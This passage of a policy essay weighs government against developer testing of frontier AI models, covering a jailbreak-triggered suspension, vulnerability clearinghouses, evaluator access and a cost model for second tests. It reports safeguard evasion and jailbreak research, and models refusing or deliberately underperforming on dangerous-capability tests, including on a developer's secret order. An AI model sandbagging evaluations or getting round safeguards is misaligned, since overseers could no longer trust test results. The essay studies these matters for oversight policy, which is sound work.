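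The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the order took Mythos 5 away from the vetted partners who were using it for defence and had no need to evade those safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks.

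The new classifier probably did little to reduce misuse, because Anthropic's system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which hinders defenders.

### What a settled process would have changed

The directive arrived ten days after Executive Order 14409, and agencies had until August to design the testing framework the order called for. Finishing early might not have helped, because the framework covers voluntary access before a release and Amazon's finding reached officials after one. The order doesn't authorise mandatory approval of new models, yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

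A process that covered released models could have required officials to try the same requests on other models before acting. Anthropic pointed to GPT-5.5 on the day of the directive, so the comparison could have been quick, and CAISI had the staff to check it. Officials would probably then have asked for a fix while Fable 5 stayed available, and left Mythos 5 alone.

They would also have needed a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's method would seem to score low on the first two, since it added nothing and worked for one kind of task. It might score high on the last two, because asking a model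 to fix code takes little skill. Anthropic hasn't said how to combine the scores. The added ability ought to count most, because an easy way to get help that is already freely available isn't very dangerous.

Such a process would also delay action against a real danger. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, criminals could have used Mythos-level abilities throughout a two-week consultation. A government therefore has good reason to keep an emergency power that it could use at once, as long as it then had to give written reasons and run the comparison within a few days.

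Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear and fair procedures. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, said the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and overly complex but at least predictable. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

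Obedience alone would not have stopped the model from helping, because a request to repair a codebase looks legitimate and an obedient model could easily treat it as allowed by its developer's rules. Officials would still have had to decide whether the help mattered.

### How much warning an early test gives

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The delay is the same whether or not the closed model is obedient.

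Lead time is how long defenders have between learning of a dangerous ability and facing attackers who all have it. AISI measures the gap between a model's release and the release of an open model that matches it, so testing before release adds to the lead time. If testers get a model six weeks before its release and open models catch up four months after it, defenders have about five and a half months.

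They need most of that time. If testers take two weeks to confirm a result and warn software makers, the makers take six weeks to find and repair the flaws that such a model could exploit, and organisations take three months to install the repairs, the whole process takes five months.

| When the government tests | Open models catch up in 4 months | Open models catch up in 7 months |
|---|---|---|
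| Six weeks before release | Half a month to spare | 3.5 months to spare |
| On the day of release | One month too late | 2 months to spare |

In the shorter case, the six weeks of early access determine whether defenders finish in time. This is probably the best argument for testing before release, and it applies equally to obedient models.

Three months is optimistic for many organisations. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that 45% of the IT service management providers surveyed in a 2026 assessment by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took longer than that to install critical repairs on critical systems. Providers that needed more than three and a half months would be late in the shorter case even with an early test.

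The lead may also shrink. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so limiting a release to trusted partners may slow it. On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already written, in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop reports that they expected the advanced hacking abilities of models such as Fable 5 to be widely available within the year, despite companies' efforts to restrict them. The agencies cited no secret evidence for that forecast.

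Warnings about biology call for different protections. Screening synthetic DNA orders, one of the measures in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, hinders an attacker no matter which model gave the instructions. But a law that requires screening may take longer to pass than the few months of warning a test provides. A government would do better to prepare the rules in advance and bring them into force if a test result is alarming.

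### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The United States has built a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14409 called for it, and the White House announced it on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it.

Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws that AI models have found, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. It then discloses the flaws to the people who can fix them through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A White House official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers would decide which flaws were most urgent and help fix them. This should stop several companies from paying to scan the same program.

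Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, and it declined to name the companies taking part. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first.

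That help would be valuable, because models now find flaws faster than people can deal with them. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in one batch and credited AI for the volume, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Attackers were already exploiting only one of them. Of more than 4,000 Microsoft flaws that year, only 26 had appeared on CISA's list of exploited flaws, about one in 150. An administrator who knew which flaws attackers would exploit next could leave most of the others for later.

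That same month, OpenAI gave an example of how to use lead time. It used an unreleased cyber model to search the Linux kernel for flaws and got 948 working exploits that turn limited access to a machine into full control. The computing cost about $1.2 million. Hackaday reports that OpenAI is giving the bugs and fixes to the kernel's developers, starting with the most critical. An attacker with a comparable open model could run the same search a few months later, but would find fewer flaws on machines whose owners had installed the fixes.

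Installing a fix is often the slow part. An Anthropic employee reported a Linux flaw that lets an intruder take over some servers remotely, and the kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October. On 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and saw scans that seemed to be looking for the flaw. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can often build an attack within days.

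### The encryption warning of December 2026

A warning can also be too vague to act on. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had reported findings that affect the security of some current cryptographic systems. Cryptography protects bank transfers, medical records and software updates. The agencies had assessed the findings with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they didn't name the affected systems or set deadlines, according to The Paypers.

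The same day, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told them to remove several unapproved methods, some of them common on the public internet, without claiming that anyone had broken them. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical research on attacking lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer quantum-resistant methods. It was unclear whether the agencies meant that research. The NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged, which suggests that the agencies either meant something else or didn't think the research was serious enough to change the standards.

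By the next day, experts were urging calm. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should upgrade quickly, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others backed the government's call to upgrade in a joint statement that the Associated Press described as rare (*Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems*, 2026).

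The agencies may have had a good reason to be vague. Naming a weak method would have told attackers where to look, and replacing encryption takes years. The government's own deadlines for replacing it in its most important systems are 2030 and 2031, while an AI test gives only a few months of warning. But a hospital's IT manager couldn't tell from the announcement whether to replace anything that week. The agencies could have said which kinds of system were unaffected, or whether the attacks needed a quantum computer, without revealing how any attack worked.

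A warning comes too late to protect some data. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Upgrading the encryption protects future messages but not those already copied.

### What CAISI no longer publishes

CAISI used to publish reports on how safely particular models performed. It joined AISI in a public assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but by August members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees a wider effort to treat decisions about model safety as national security matters that need secrecy. He thinks officials should explain those decisions in public.

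The Fable 5 case shows one drawback of governments not publishing their test findings. CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is the most useful independent evidence on whether the suspension was justified. The public knows that opinion only through Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from a favourable one, and can't check how long CAISI tested the safeguards or what it tried.

Secrecy also keeps results from people who could act on them. A bank that learned that a new model could take over networks like its own could make repairs sooner. As a partial remedy, *After Mythos*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence combine classified intelligence with CAISI's information, then send warnings to federal agencies and industry at suitable levels of classification. Large banks and power companies might benefit,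 but a small clinic probably has nobody with a security clearance, and current models can most easily attack poorly defended organisations like that.

Some details need protection. In October 2026 news of a flaw called php2shell leaked a day early, and a researcher published a reconstruction before a fix existed. Attempts to exploit it began before most administrators knew about it, according to Hackaday's summary of an account by the security company Akamai. Working jailbreaks and lists of test questions need the same care. But CAISI could publish which model it tested, when, with how much computing power, what the model scored and what the developer then changed. AISI already publishes much of this, and companies still give it models.

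### Results that changed nothing

The clearest example is the pre-release testing of Fable 5's safeguards. Government testers worked for weeks and found no universal jailbreak, but the model still went offline three days after its release, when officials acted on a report of a much smaller weakness. Those officials had not taken part in the tests.

AISI's jailbreak results have had little effect on releases because it has found ways round the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. In February 2026 it also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These results give governments no basis for blocking some models and not others. Governments could instead set a minimum for the time or money needed to find a jailbreak, which differs greatly between models, but none has published one.

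The British and American governments could do even less about Kimi K3, although it had once taken over the simulated company network in their joint test. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese and had no testing agreement with either government. By September, Kimi K3 was among the leading open-weight models, available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

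## Whether developers' own tests could replace government tests

The American companies whose models governments test also run their own tests. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 in-house, and outside evaluators such as AISI did the rest. If the companies' tests are good enough, governments could stop duplicating them and spend the money on other things, such as helping hospitals install software patches.

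### Thresholds, tests and system cards

A developer of leading models typically publishes a policy that names a few dangerous abilities and describes a threshold for each, along with the safeguards the developer will add when a model reaches it. The developer tests new models against those thresholds and reports the results in a system card published with the model. The card for Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long.

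Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 when it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

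In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and admitted that the CB-2 decision was much less clear than for earlier models. The most worrying evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imagined engineered disease. Three specialised in plant diseases, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

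If specialist training made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The result therefore fits Anthropic's reading that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are too few to prove it. Anthropic's trial of chemical weapons planning was also small, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold because it was poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. Testers also noticed that it stated invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up. Yet the company believed that the model could speed up expert teams working on a new biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. This uplift fell below the threshold because Anthropic defined CB-2 by whether a model can replace an expert. A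 minister who read only that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold would be misled about how much the model could help such teams. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

To its credit, Anthropic still gave the public version, Fable 5, new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and it planned to offer the full biological abilities only to vetted users. It also conceded that a sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

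OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, under which it gave GPT-6 Astra the top cyber rating, Critical. The company strengthened its safeguards once it thought Astra might reach that level, and it released the model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, monitors all its tool use, and paused internal projects that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI says a group of testers got access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow.

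The rating is some evidence that a developer can assess its own models honestly, because it brought OpenAI extra cost and delay. But it also advertised how capable the model was, which gave OpenAI an incentive to assign it.

### How much the policies promise

Some of these policies are much vaguer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve policies that companies had published after a 2024 international summit in Seoul, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

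Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies and found that all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and seven of the twelve don't mention internal audit. Several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most of the twelve could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use.

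The grades have serious limits. They cover only what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed policy can outscore a careful one with a short policy. The scorers checked whether a commitment existed but not whether it was any good, and they deliberately chose a demanding standard. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the policy of the Emirati company G42, which came third. They disclosed this, but it shows how hard it is to find graders with no ties to the companies they grade. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they graded.

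Even so, the study gives a good reason not to rely on policies alone. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Its draft policy set specific thresholds for cyber ability, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests. The final policy, published in August 2025, left out those thresholds.

### The case for leaving testing to developers

A developer has advantages in testing its own model that a government tester would struggle to copy. It can test versions at several stages of training and start months before release, whereas Executive Order 14409 gives American agencies at most 30 days. It can also see how customers misuse its products. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult real conversations, which no company would readily give to any government.

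The developer also knows what it trained the model on, which matters for testing safeguards. OpenAI used automated attackers to write jailbreaks, then trained Astra to resist them. It kept one attacker out of the training and used it to write half the test prompts, to check whether Astra had learned to resist attacks in general or only those in its training. An outside tester who doesn't know the training data could easily test a model on attacks it was trained to resist, and so overestimate its safeguards.

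Developers also have more money and staff than government testers. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel alone used computing worth nearly an eighth of CAISI's annual budget. When a company's testers find a weakness, they can work with the people who built the model to fix it.

If models became obedient, these advantages would grow. At present a developer can't fully trust its own results, because the model may hold back without being asked. Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos 5 without its usual refusals still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic thought the effect too small to change its conclusions. A developer with an obedient model wouldn't have this worry, but a government tester would still have to worry that the developer had told the model to hold back.

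### What developers can't supply

One objection to relying on developers' own tests is that developers earn money by releasing models, which can bias the results even if nobody falsifies anything. The company chooses the threshold and the tests, decides when to stop looking for a better prompt, and settles the close calls. Mythos 5 was a close call on CB-2, and one Anthropic official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision.

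Developers also lack classified information, especially about nuclear weapons. Their results are hard to compare because each company picks its own tests.

The choice of tests can change how capable a model looks. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company that has no agreement with CAISI. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, the model looked roughly as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI ran nine tests that it had committed to in advance, two of them unpublished, and concluded that the model was closer to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

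The gap between the two sets of results was widest on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek's model did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on three mathematics exams, but it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 32% to 46% on hacking challenges. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on one science exam to check that it was running the model properly. There was no sign that DeepSeek had lied, but like other companies, it had reported tests that showed its model in a good light.

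CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's model mainly tested general ability. Only one of the nine tests concerned hacking, and none measured help with biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also gave models a limited token budget for each cyber challenge, and AISI's experiments suggest that small budgets understate the strongest models' abilities. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* added that CAISI probably has a political agenda, since its report shows the American lead widening while an independent index shows it holding steady. The suspicion is reasonable, because an earlier CAISI report on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking measured censorship as well as cyber ability, and CAISI found the model heavily censored in Chinese. But the dispute over the trend doesn't affect the finding that DeepSeek's choice of tests made its model look about six months more advanced.

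Some developers publish no safety policy to check. When the 2025 study was done, six companies that had promised policies at Seoul had published none, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Stelling and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba had not promised one. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, was not among the twelve companies that had published one.

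Governments can test these companies' models without their cooperation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. The hacking results gave defenders some idea of what the model could do before its weights were due out, and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. To test the American models in the comparison, the testers had needed versions with safeguards switched off. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, they ran only some of their usual tests, so the assessment was incomplete. But defenders relying on Moonshot for a warning would have received one only if the company chose to give it.

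American companies don't claim that their own tests make CAISI unnecessary. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that the centre's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. While preparing Astra, OpenAI committed to working alongside governments and safety institutes, and it has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. Companies do benefit from government testing, since it makes a release look more responsible and a tester with no power to block the release is little burden. Still, they know better than anyone where their own testing is weak.

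### What a second test is worth

The US government runs CAISI and also encourages companies to build their own testing teams and hire outside evaluators. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press, "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?"

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes society 100 units of harm, and restricting any model, safe or dangerous, loses 5 units of benefits. Every test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and the tests' errors are independent. The decision-maker restricts a model if any test flags it.

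If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and the developer's test catches 70% of those, it misses 30, for a loss of 3,000 units. The developer restricts the 70 it caught and 90 safe models it wrongly flagged, which adds a loss of 800 units. The total loss is 3,800 units, or 3.8 per model.

A state test that catches 80% of dangerous models would find 24 of the 30 that the developer missed, but it would also wrongly flag another 81 safe models. Adding it would roughly halve the average loss, to 1.925 units per model.

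Next, suppose that models become obedient and each test catches 95% of dangerous models. The developer's test alone lowers the cost to 1.425. The state's test then catches nearly all of the five dangerous models that remain in each thousand, but it also wrongly flags another 81 safe ones, which offsets most of the benefit. The second test therefore lowers the cost only to 1.379, a reduction of about 0.05 units per model, which is one-fortieth of the reduction it produced before.

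| Situation | Cost of dangerous releases | Cost of restrictions | Total per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test catches 70% | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| State test that catches 80% added | 0.6 | 1.325 | 1.925 |
| Obedient models: developer's test catches 95% | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.425 |
| Obedient models: state test that catches 95% added | 0.025 | 1.354 | 1.379 |
| Obedient models: developer ignores its test | 10 | 0 | 10 |
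| Obedient models: state acts on its own 95% test | 0.5 | 0.925 | 1.425 |

All but the last two rows assume that the developer acts as though it bore the whole loss from a disaster. Suppose it bears only 5 of the 100 units, with the victims and the public bearing the rest, but still loses the full 5 units whenever it restricts a model. Of the 185 models its 95% test flags, 95 (about 51%) are dangerous. The developer would lose about 2.6 units on average by releasing a flagged model and 5 by restricting it. So it releases every model, whatever its test finds, and society loses an average of 10 units per model, the same as with no testing.

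A better test would not help, because the developer would lose 5 units either way even if it were certain that a model was dangerous. A state with the same 95% test and the power to restrict models would cut the cost from 10 to 1.425.

The same is true when the relevant knowledge is secret. If a developer cannot tell whether its model gives correct advice about a nuclear weapon, it has no information to act on and releases every model, and a government test that can check the advice is just as valuable.

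If a model is obedient, a government gains little by repeating a competent and honest developer's test, but it gains a great deal by testing what the developer can't or by acting when the developer is unwilling to.

### Where the example could mislead

The numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions favour the argument. The table shows how changing them affects the value of the second test. In each case the models are obedient and the developer acts on its results.

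| Change to the example | Developer's test alone | With the state's test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.425 | 1.379 |
| Obedience raises the catch rates only slightly, to 75% for the developer and 85% for the state | 3.325 | 1.711 |
| Both tests miss the same dangerous models, but their false alarms are unrelated | 1.425 | 1.83 |
| A dangerous release costs 1,000 units instead of 100 | 5.925 | 1.604 |

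The rise in catch rates to 95% is probably the weakest assumption. Obedience makes a model try its best, but testers also miss dangerous abilities because of poor prompts, small budgets and trials with too few people. So far there is little evidence that models have distorted biology tests much by holding back. If obedience raised the catch rates by only five percentage points, the state's test would still roughly halve the cost, and governments would have good reason to keep testing.

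It is also doubtful that government and developer tests are independent. AISI and the developers often use similar methods, hire from the same small group of people and read each other's papers. If both testers miss the same dangerous models, a second test adds only false alarms, and the cost rises from 1.425 to 1.83. Repeating the developer's test questions would therefore be a poor use of CAISI's $10 million. A government can make its tests more independent by using, for instance, classified data or people who have investigated real weapons plots.

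The size of the disaster matters most for biology. If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 units, relying on one 95% test leads to a loss of 5.925 units per model, more than the 5 units lost by restricting every model without testing. Using both tests makes it worthwhile again to release the models that pass. A second test can therefore be valuable even when models are obedient, if a single mistake could start an epidemic. It may be worthless for smaller dangers. If a dangerous release caused a loss of 90 units, the losses prevented by the second test would almost exactly equal the losses from its false alarms.

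The example may be too harsh on developers in assuming that they bear only 5 of the 100 units. A developer that bore about 10 would start acting on its test results, and lawsuits, reputation and employees' consciences might well add up to that. Anthropic restricted Fable 5's biological abilities even though the model hadn't crossed the company's own threshold, and OpenAI limited who could use Astra's strongest hacking skills, so neither company behaved like the developer in the example that releases everything. But a government can't assume that their competitors will do the same, or that these companies will when they are short of money.

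The example's assumptions also favor the state. AISI and CAISI cannot block a release, so their tests change nothing when a developer ignores the results. A state that bore none of the losses from restricting models might restrict all of them. The loss would then be 5 units per model, compared with 1.425 under a careful state. An obedient model will also deliberately do badly on a test if its developer orders it to. If secret orders cut the state's catch rate from 95% to 30%, the loss would be 7.6 units per model, even if the state could block releases. A government that expects developers to resist it therefore needs the power to inspect as well as restrict.

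### Outside evaluators

Developers increasingly say that private evaluators can supply the missing independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that staff from METR, a non-profit known for its time-horizon measurements, had begun working with access much like an employee's. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. It wants evaluators to be experts who hold no shares in the company.

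Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

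Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that helped build some of the virology tests, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of the three access tiers that Anthropic is developing and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

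This allocation of access makes sense while models disobey, because METR is best known for studying what models do on their own. If models became obedient, most of the remaining danger would be misuse, and the group that specialises in biological weapons would need the deeper access and the freedom to publish.

A company that wanted its obedient model to fail a government test would have to write the secret order somewhere or train the model to underperform, and embedded evaluators would have a much better chance of noticing this than government testers outside the company. A government could then run the tests that need classified knowledge while an embedded evaluator checked that the government had the right copy of the model. The agreements don't currently give evaluators this role, and METR's lack of access to model design might make some kinds of tampering harder to find.

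OpenAI has moved more slowly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are good choices and their work is valuable, but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. He suspects OpenAI was quietly retreating from its stronger commitment, though he hopes the agreements will turn out to be a pilot.

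OpenAI and Anthropic invited outside evaluators voluntarily and can choose different ones next year. In October Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The right to publish matters because, in the worked example, an evaluator who can only advise changes nothing when the developer has decided to release. An evaluator who can publish gives the developer more reason to act on a bad result, because customers, insurers and courts will know about it. This might move the developer from bearing 5 units to bearing 10.

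Several evaluators have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked these evaluators for those ties. The ties don't make their measurements wrong, but they give a company or minister who dislikes a finding an excuse to dismiss it. Government testers also face suspicion, as CAISI did over DeepSeek, but voters can at least replace the people in charge.

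### Auditors and state law

Six companies agreed under the September 2026 White House accord to hire external auditors. They also aim to have an independent committee of their boards review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. The accord's controls mainly target models that disobey. If models obeyed reliably, an auditor checking those controls would find little, even if a customer was planning an attack. The accord could become useful against misuse if the companies extended the audit to their uplift tests and customer vetting. The auditor would still work for the company and could not compare its results with another signatory's unless both companies agreed.

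California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Many policies promise only that a company "may consider" something, which makes a violation hard to establish. The maximum fine for one violation is also less than OpenAI spent on computing for its search of the Linux kernel. Fining companies for violating their own policies also gives them a reason to promise less in those policies.

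A stronger state law would require an outside audit of the dangerous-capability tests themselves, give the auditor the right to publish, and require that a regulator receive the full report. This would address the developer's freedom to dismiss its evaluator, but it would not cover open-weight models from companies that do no business in the state. A state auditor would also have no more access to nuclear secrets than Anthropic does.

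The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an arrangement that comes closer to covering the gaps, in which the Defense Department would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to check the classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and because their government contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. An extra assessor would take up some of the short time before a release, but the centres could check both the developer's results and the NSA's. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

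## Dangers created by government testing itself

A government agency that receives a model with its safeguards off for testing could also use it to break into foreign networks or search its own citizens' messages. Current models hinder this slightly because they sometimes refuse or wander off the task. An obedient model would carry out an attack on a foreign ministry as reliably as one on a simulated company, so the agency would become one of its controllers.

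The agency's control over the model depends on how the developer provides it. If testers send requests to the developer's servers, the developer can notice requests that don't look like tests and cut the agency off. If the model runs on a classified system, as in the nuclear tests, the developer sees little or nothing of how it is used. If the agency holds the model's weights, it has more control over the model than the developer does.

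On a classified system, a developer may have only a contract to rely on. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, under a policy that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

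The same policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, so the US government didn't need a test as a pretext for hacking with Claude. Ordinary contracts probably do more than testing to give states control of AI models. But testing also gives governments access to models before release, often without safeguards, including models from companies that might refuse to sell them for such uses.

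### A tester that also attacks

The NSA spies on foreign computer systems, and since 2010 its director has also led US Cyber Command, the military force that attacks them. Under Executive Order 14409 the same director decides which models are above the classified threshold. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models. The official didn't say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme.

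A tester has good reason to want every model, because it can't know in advance which ones are dangerous. But the NSA's hackers would have uses for them too, and a test can produce weapons even if nobody misuses the model. If an NSA test found unknown flaws in real products, as Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra did, the agency would have an interest in keeping the flaws for spying instead of reporting them to the software's makers. The US government reviews such choices through a process that includes the NSA, but individual decisions are usually secret.

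The NSA also has a reason to set the threshold low, since each additional covered model could give the government up to 30 more days of access. The Federation of American Scientists separately argues that when one official both sets the standard and applies it, no outside party with the right expertise can catch mistakes.

The federation proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, but these centres work under Pentagon contracts, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They would probably notice a badly designed benchmark but would be in a weaker position to report that the NSA's hackers had borrowed a model. The federation's proposal doesn't give them that job.

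The case for the NSA's involvement is strong. Its staff break into well-defended systems for a living, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work on a real target. They also know of unpublished flaws, which helps them tell whether a model has found something new. CAISI could not easily hire such people on $10 million a year. But these reasons only support having NSA staff write and mark the tests, which they can do without the model.

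### Theft, insiders and leaked results

The NSA has lost dangerous tools before. It found a flaw in Microsoft Windows, kept it secret for years and built an attack called EternalBlue to exploit it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. In May the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. A stolen AI model could be worse than EternalBlue, which one fix stops, because the model can look for new flaws.

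In the hypothetical case of a hundred attackers, good refusals limited extra successes to 0.008 a year, and publishing the weights raised them to 0.4. If a testing agency has a 1% chance each year of losing the weights to thieves who spread them, it adds about 0.004 expected successes a year, half the number that occur despite good refusals. Three such agencies would add about 0.012. Tests that require handing over the weights are worth running only if they prevent more harm than theft of the weights is expected to cause.

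Insiders are as hard to stop as thieves. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Congress of 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers, in several cases to spy on partners or former partners. Those employees had to run their searches and read the results themselves, whereas an obedient model would summarise years of someone's messages in minutes for anyone with a valid login.

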